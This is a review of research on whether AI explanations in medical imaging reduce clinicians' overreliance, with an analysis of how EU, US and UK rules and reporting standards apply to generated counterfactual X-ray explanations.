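*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with AI suggestions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on the AI, even though the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. The review also describes an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

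Researchers have tried adding warnings, changing how the advice appears, and replacing the explanation. Any of these can reduce overreliance simply by making people ignore the AI.

### General warnings and uncertainty highlighting

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is meant to make people check the answer, but it doesn't specify what to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of several kinds of cue and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the ChatGPT notice did not measurably change how medical students used diagnostic advice.

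More specific warnings look more promising. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task, although Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence limited. A warning for a chest X-ray classifier might be that it often responds to chest tubes, so the doctor would know what to look for.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, which may itself discourage overreliance, and then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often. A control group saw a direct answer with an explanation, and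 the other groups saw one of three altered versions:

- a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information
- red or pink highlighting on words the model had been unsure of
- an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion

The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as acceptance.

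| Version of the advice | Logic: good advice accepted | Logic: bad advice accepted | Jars: good advice accepted | Jars: bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced acceptance of bad advice. Acceptance of good advice also seemed to fall, though not significantly. With the jars, the implicit answer significantly reduced acceptance of both good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues concluded that the interventions could reduce overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

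Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the advice is good in 80 of every 100 disagreements. At the rates for the logic questions, people would choose correctly about 62 times in the control group and 54 times with highlighting. Highlighting would stop people from following some bad advice, but it would lead them to reject even more good advice.

The disclaimer was the exception, raising the ratio of good advice accepted to bad advice accepted from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = 0.04). But this was one of many comparisons, and the ratio did not improve significantly for the jars. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

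Highlighting may have done poorly because it is easy to misread. The darker colour marked words that the model gave less than about a 37% chance of coming next. A word can be improbable because the model could have phrased the same point in several ways, so the colour doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful claim. The researchers explained what the colours meant but not how they chose the words. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighting gained more confidence when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right.

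More information about uncertainty does not necessarily help clinicians either. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested AI support with increasing levels of explanation on 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. According to the systematic review, the added detail included confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location, and clinicians were less accurate with it than with the AI's answer alone. The detail may have made them accept more wrong answers, reject more right ones, or both.

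### Designs that slow the reader or argue both sides

Other designs withhold the AI's conclusion so that the doctor has to weigh the evidence. Both positive safety results in the systematic review came from studies of such designs, led by Federico Cabitza of the University of Milano-Bicocca.

In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays. After each doctor gave a diagnosis, the system showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that did not. The doctor could then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The systematic review reports this as a significant improvement, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.53.

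That p-value comes from a test that treats the answers before and after seeing the similar cases as unrelated. Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, correcting 11 mistakes and making five new ones. A test based on those 16 changes gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the improvement could be due to chance. It might also have come from looking at the X-ray a second time, since no group looked again without the similar cases. None of the six residents became more accurate, although residents found the cases more useful than specialists did.

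The study also can't show that the design reduces overreliance, because the system never gave a diagnosis that doctors could wrongly accept. Withholding the diagnosis means doctors lose any benefit from a correct one. Because two of the three similar cases matched the doctor's first answer, the display could reinforce a mistake in that answer.

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) showed doctors heatmaps for opposing diagnoses instead of a recommendation. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with the maps. Experienced doctors improved on the complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, and the researchers suggest that weighing two arguments may have taken them too much mental effort.

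Here too, the doctors received no definite advice, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether they would have become better at rejecting wrong advice. Showing a heatmap for each side also doesn't make the heatmaps faithful. Both are misleading if neither reflects what the classifier used.

The jar experiment better shows the drawbacks this kind of effort can have. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people who had to work out the AI's estimate themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group. Many seem to have skipped the calculation and kept their own estimate, even when the advice would have improved it.

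### Real cases in place of generated images

A system can also show X-rays of real patients who had the diagnosis the AI has proposed. The doctor compares them with the current patient's X-ray and decides whether the diagnosis fits. Unlike a counterfactual image, a real X-ray can't contain a finding that a generator has added.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician saw 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four formats, and chose each diagnosis from a list of 14 options. The AI was right about two thirds of the X-rays. The table shows the physicians' accuracy.

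| What physicians saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four real X-rays | 69% | 27% |

With real X-rays, accuracy across all cases was about 55%, compared with about 52% for the AI's diagnosis alone. This advantage could easily be due to chance, because each figure in the table has a confidence interval that extends at least 12 points on either side. Solomon and colleagues describe 70% as the overall accuracy with real X-rays, but that figure covers only the cases in which the AI was right.

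When the AI was wrong, accuracy was about the same in every format. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the physicians relied on their own expertise. But like the primary care physicians in the skin study, they had low accuracy without AI (24%). Their accuracy had little room to fall, so we can't tell from the scores whether the real X-rays reduced overreliance.

Showing doctors similar cases may not help them notice a wrong diagnosis. If the AI wrongly diagnoses a mass, the system retrieves X-rays of four genuine masses, and the doctor has to notice that the patient's X-ray looks different. In the study by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice reduced laypeople's accuracy more when it came with similar photographs than when it came with only a confidence level. Adding cases with other diagnoses, as the orthopaedic study did, would at least let the doctor compare the patient's X-ray with the alternatives.

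Real cases also don't show which feature the classifier used. If four X-rays of a pneumothorax all contained chest tubes, the doctor couldn't tell whether the classifier had relied on the air around the lung or on the tube.

### Access to the underlying evidence

Written advice can cite its sources so that readers can check its claims. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, and judged whether each source supported the answer. They could then change their own answer.

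Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how often they switched answers, depending on whether they thought at least one source supported the advice.

| Situation | Saw support | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to the right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right at first, gave up that answer when the advice was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

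When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported the assistant's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But overreliance on wrong answers was much higher when a source seemed to support them.

The study can't show that the sources caused this difference, because no group saw the same answers without them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge whether the sources supported an answer separately from whether the answer was right, but that is hard to do. The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

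People may not look at the evidence when they most need it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people without special expertise to evaluate an AI's fact-checks, with two source documents they could open on the same screen. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the documents.

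Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so it doesn't show whether access reduced overreliance. In an earlier study, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, although they opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues, who cite that study, suspect that the sources' reputations mattered more than their contents.

A doctor can check a description or a generated finding against the original scan, which is the evidence about the patient. But the scan can't show what the classifier used.

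### Labels and displays for generated images

A label saying that an image is synthetic should stop a doctor from mistaking a generated finding for one of the patient's own. Such information affected decisions in the teaching study by Mohr and colleagues, but the participants had no AI diagnosis to accept or reject.

Even a legally required label shows only where the image came from. It would be the same whether or not the classifier had used the feature shown. In the earlier hypothetical example of the opacity and the chest tube, an accurate label would mark both areas as altered, although the tube accounted for most of the change in score. A doctor could still conclude that the classifier had recognized the opacity. Printing the change in score beside each marked area would correct that impression.

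Marking the altered areas is easiest when the software edits only part of an image. Afaq and Raza's editor already produces a mask of the area it changes. Their readers checked the images for unintended changes, but the study did not compare diagnoses made with and without the mask. Latent Shift redraws the whole X-ray, so nearly every pixel may differ slightly. The developer would have to decide which differences are large enough to mark.

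Showing the original X-ray beside the altered copy should make the changes easier to find, but participants in Mohr and colleagues' study were only slightly better at identifying the real X-ray when they saw a pair. For Latent Shift, the display should also include the redrawn X-ray without any edits, because a doctor could otherwise mistake details lost in compression for part of the explanation.

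Showing several different counterfactual images could reveal that more than one change reverses the classifier's answer. Bender and colleagues found a hidden shortcut this way, but they did not test the images with clinicians. A doctor would also have more images to interpret, and the breast cancer study showed that extra detail can lower accuracy.

A display could also include the result of a faithfulness test, such as whether the edit changes the answer of a second copy of the classifier. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) argues for a related approach, showing doctors relevant reference cases and information about the AI's reliability instead of explanations. This is a proposal, not a trial. A faithfulness score could also mislead, because a doctor might read "90% faithful" as a 90% chance that the diagnosis is right. An explanation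 that accurately shows a classifier mistaking a skin fold for a collapsed lung would deserve a high score, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

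## What regulators and reporting standards require

The main rules on medical AI in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom do not mention counterfactual images, so manufacturers must work out how more general rules apply. Suppose a company starts selling a classifier in December 2026 that scores chest X-rays for pneumothorax. Beside each positive X-ray, the screen shows a generated copy without the pneumothorax, under the heading "Why the AI gave this answer".

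Regulators could require the company to tell doctors that the copy is generated, and to test whether it is faithful to the classifier and how it affects doctors' decisions.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that informs diagnoses generally needs such an assessment, so the hypothetical product is high-risk.

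The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and several other regulated products. Lawmakers said that the technical standards companies would need were late.

The company may avoid these duties for longer. A system already on sale by that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and once one copy has been sold in time, the same exemption applies to later copies of that model. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But the company could keep selling an unchanged product to private clinics indefinitely without complying. Developers often update AI products, though, and a significant design change would end the exemption.

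The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit some duties where medical device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties. In December 2025, it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, but the July amendments removed only machinery from them.

### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 covers the information that makers give to "deployers", which here means hospitals. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for hospitals to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explanation techniques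 among the ways to comply.

Article 13 doesn't require the company to show a counterfactual image. If it does, there is a good argument that the image must be reasonably faithful, because a hospital can't interpret a score correctly from a picture that misrepresents how the classifier reached it. If the company knows that its generator tends to remove chest tubes along with the air, the instructions should probably warn doctors about this. But Article 13 sets no test or minimum score for faithfulness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify whether that includes explanations. Technical standards could fill this gap.

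Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the product must enable the people who oversee it to interpret its output correctly and to "remain aware" of automation bias, a tendency to rely on the output too much. The company might comply by providing training and an on-screen warning. It would not have to show that doctors accepted fewer wrong answers as a result, and general warnings have had weak and mixed effects in trials.

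A looser duty, in the amended Article 4, already applies. The company and its customers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital could reasonably respond by teaching radiologists what a counterfactual image can and can't prove, and the Act doesn't require it to check what they have learned.

### Marking the generated X-ray

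Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies whose AI systems generate or manipulate images to mark the results in a form that software can read. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The duty does not cover standard editing or changes that leave the image substantially the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt, for example, technical processing in medical devices, including boxes, contours and heatmaps, but require marking when software inserts, removes or replaces objects in a way that changes an image's meaning.

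The second example fits the hypothetical product better, although the guidelines don't mention counterfactual images. Removing a pneumothorax makes a sick patient's X-ray look healthy, which is hard to call a minor change. The edited copy is also a complete X-ray that someone could save or forward without the original, so the company would seem to have a weak argument if it replied that the original stays on the screen and the copy only annotates it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

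A rule about where images come from can reasonably exempt heatmaps, since people are unlikely to mistake a coloured overlay for part of the patient. But the rule then doesn't protect against unfaithful heatmaps. The exemption also covers image "reconstruction", though a company would struggle to argue that false anatomy, such as the fat that looked like air in the FDA scientists' test, is a minor alteration.

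Two narrower exemptions are also unlikely to help. One covers business applications with strictly technical output that a limited group of professionals uses inside the organisation. The guidelines give engineering designs and maintenance instructions as examples. An X-ray copy in a patient's record probably would not qualify, because it could reach other hospitals or the patient. The other covers images that software generates in real time and never stores, but only if marking them is not technically feasible and viewers know that AI made them. The company could probably mark a still image without much difficulty.

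Even a properly marked image may look no different to a radiologist. The company must provide a means of detection, but the European Commission expects people to use it when they want to check an image's origin. A doctor who has no reason to be suspicious might never check.

Article 50 requires the hospital to visibly label only certain content, including "deep fakes". A deep fake resembles something that exists, or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The guidelines take the setting and the expected audience into account. A radiologist who knows what the copy is and sees it next to the original is unlikely to be deceived. But an uncaptioned copy in a record that other doctors would read could well count as a deep fake, even if nobody meant to mislead them.

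The Act separately requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that tools meant only for trained health professionals can be exempt, because the interaction is obvious to them. But a doctor who knows that a product uses AI may still not know which of two X-rays the AI has altered.

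### A right to an explanation, but rarely of an X-ray

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI, but it probably doesn't cover the hypothetical product. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit. The X-ray classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III.

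There may be an exception for triage. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a company might sell the same classifier to decide whose X-ray an emergency department reads first. If that use counts as triage, a patient harmed by a delay could ask the hospital to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A clear explanation in words would probably be enough, and the hospital would not have to provide a picture.

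*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right. The July amendments kept that date, but they moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the Act as requiring explanations from everyone who deploys a high-risk system. Article 86 is narrower and leaves out most medical devices. The paper's account of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is better supported. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions, but in most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation.

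AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, says that where the GDPR right does apply, it takes priority over Article 86. The right also comes closer than Article 86 to requiring that an explanation be faithful. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. By that standard, an attractive but unfaithful picture would not be enough. In 2023, the Court had held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might try the same argument against a doctor who always accepted the classifier's answer, but it would be hard to prove.

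### Medical device rules already in force

In December 2026, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, matters more to the company than the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to prove that a device is safe and performs as intended, to reduce the risk of errors in use, and to support their claims with a clinical evaluation. An outside assessor, called a notified body, checks the evidence.

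The regulation has no rule specifically on explanations, but Article 7 forbids manufacturers from misleading users about what a device does, including by claiming functions it doesn't have. The heading "Why the AI gave this answer" is a claim about what the device does. If the company had never tested whether the copy reflected the classifier, the assessor could reasonably ask for evidence or a different heading. The company could avoid the problem by calling the picture "An example of a similar X-ray without pneumothorax". That label would be more honest, but doctors might still read the picture as an explanation.

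The assessor could also ask for a reader study, but the regulation doesn't require one that compares the classifier with and without the counterfactual image. The company could therefore show that the whole product helps doctors without testing whether the image itself helps.

### Binding rules and guidance in the United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding an explanation to an image classifier would not qualify it. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but it can't remove this exclusion through guidance because the exclusion is in the statute.

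The hypothetical product is therefore a medical device, and the requirements for it depend partly on what it does. For common types of radiology software that mark suspicious areas, FDA regulations require results showing that readers perform better with the device. If a product only flags urgent scans, the manufacturer has to show that it triages effectively, which doesn't require the same kind of reader study.

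The requirement to improve reader performance is the strongest binding rule on user effects considered here, but it applies to the whole product. The company would pass if the classifier's answers helped doctors more than the counterfactual images misled them. The study could also miss an increase in overreliance if the classifier was usually right, as in the earlier example of doctors reading 100 cases.

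Federal law also prohibits false or misleading labelling, including labelling that omits important facts. As in Europe, the regulator can use this to challenge an unsupported claim that the picture explains the answer. It is less clear that failing to disclose the picture's origin would break the law, but a company that presented a generated X-ray without identifying it as generated would take a considerable risk.

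The most relevant FDA document is a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It warns that explanations and visualisations can seriously mislead users if makers don't design and validate them properly for those users, and it recommends testing them. This addresses the counterfactual image more directly than anything in the AI Act. However, neither the draft nor a final version would be binding, and the draft doesn't specify which faithfulness tests to use. Makers still have a practical reason to follow such guidance, since it indicates what FDA reviewers are likely to ask about.

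In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. These voluntary principles advise makers to communicate a device's purpose, performance and limitations clearly, and its logic when available. A company could follow them by publishing good information about the classifier without including a visual explanation.

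### Health records and the courtroom

The US health department has separate rules for certified health record software. In January 2024, it published a rule requiring developers to give users access to 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply with this software, including how they trained and validated the tools. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

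The outcome makes little difference to the hypothetical product, because a hospital would normally buy it as separate radiology software, which the rule does not cover. Even if a health record developer supplied it, a model card would describe the classifier in general and would not show whether the explanation of a particular X-ray was faithful.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could come closer to requiring proof of faithfulness, though only in court. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness. If a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, a judge would apply those standards to the machine's output, including sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

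Suppose a patient sues over a missed pneumothorax, and one side offers the counterfactual image to show why the classifier gave its answer. Under the proposed rule, the other side could ask for evidence that the method reliably shows what the classifier used. The image's realism would not be enough to establish this. If an expert presented the image, Rule 702 would already allow the same objection.

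The committee responsible for the rules published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force and, under the normal timetable for amendments, could not take effect before December 2027. It also wouldn't bind state courts, such as the one that excluded the enhanced video in State v. Puloka.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act, and no equivalent of the Act's rule on marking a generated X-ray. The company's main duties in Great Britain come from the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which grew out of older EU rules. The regulations require devices to be safe and perform as intended, but they were not written with AI explanations in mind. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices on the market and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's medical device rules.

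The MHRA's 2022 plans for software and AI included an interpretability project called Glass Box, which was meant to produce guidance on how the opacity of AI affects safety and effectiveness. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Neither the plans nor the commission's advice can bind the company unless the law changes. A British regulator could still ask for evidence that the counterfactual image is safe, because the company has a general duty to show that the device is safe.

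### What reporting standards add

Reporting standards list what researchers should include when they publish a study. Journals may require them, but a company does not have to meet them to sell a product.

The 2020 version of CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, deals with explanations most directly. It asks authors to describe any explanation methods they used, such as heatmaps, and how they validated them. A good report on the hypothetical product would include faithfulness tests, but authors could satisfy the item by reporting only how plausible radiologists found the pictures.

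DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early studies in real clinical settings, is more useful for detecting overreliance. It calls for researchers to report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for randomized trials, calls for an explanation of how the AI's output contributed to decisions and an analysis of its errors. But if every doctor in a study sees the counterfactual image, the study can't measure the image's separate effect, even if it follows both guidelines.

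### Should regulators require explanations?

The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the legal right to explanations in Article 86. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that people who don't know why an AI system made a decision can't challenge it if it is unfair or wrong. Its examples include credit, insurance and jobs. It also argues that without explanations, the organisations using AI escape proper scrutiny.

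This argument is strongest when an institution makes a decision about someone and may have reason to hide its basis. For example, a rejected loan applicant needs to know whether the bank used the wrong income figure. A patient with a suspected pneumothorax usually needs something else, such as a second reading of the X-ray or another scan. The doctor can explain the diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and images without knowing how the classifier reached its score.

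In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on explanations. They thought that doctors could not reliably use current methods to judge whether an AI was right about an individual patient, and that thorough testing was a better basis for trust. The philosopher Alex John London had similarly argued in 2019 that evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone understood how it worked.

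The comparison with aspirin has limits. A classifier can do well in one hospital and badly in another because it relies on a detail of the images, such as the side markers in the COVID-19 study. Testing in other hospitals can reveal the drop in performance, but developers may need explanations and follow-up tests to find the cause. The skin-cancer audit used counterfactual images for this purpose. This supports using explanations to investigate a classifier, but gives much weaker support for showing them to every doctor.

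In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected both positions and argued that, for important decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such a model would not need a separate generator. However, understandable models are harder to build for X-rays than for tables of facts, and they can still be wrong about a patient.

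Some of the information patients need would satisfy both sides. Ankolekar suggests telling them what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it performs poorly, and what alternatives they have. Nearly all of this comes from testing the system's performance, not from reconstructing the classifier's reasoning. Ankolekar also proposes checking afterwards whether patients can answer questions about these points, which is a better measure than whether the hospital gave them an explanation.

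For diagnostic imaging, the case for requiring performance evidence is stronger than the case for requiring explanations. Requiring an explanation with every classifier would encourage companies to add pictures or written reasons, and in several experiments, written reasons made people more likely to accept wrong answers. But when a company chooses to show an explanation, the performance evidence should cover it too. The FDA's draft comes closest to this approach because it recommends testing visualisations but doesn't require companies to provide them. A binding version could require companies to compare doctors' decisions with and without the picture, and to report the results separately for the classifier's right and wrong answers.

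The table gives the position for the hypothetical product in December 2026.

| Rules or standards | Disclose that the picture is generated? | Test its faithfulness? | Test its effect on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, with a machine-readable mark; a visible label only if it is a deep fake | No specific test; general duties start in August 2028 | No |
| EU medical device rules | No specific duty, but the maker must not mislead | Only to support the maker's claims | For the whole device, where the clinical evaluation needs it |
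| US binding rules | No specific duty, but labelling must not mislead | Only to support the maker's claims | For the whole device, if it marks suspicious areas |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | Recommends clear information about the output | Recommends validation, with no set test | Recommended |
| UK device rules | No specific duty | No specific test | No specific test of the picture |
| Reporting standards | Describe the output | Report how it was validated | Report agreement and errors in clinical studies |
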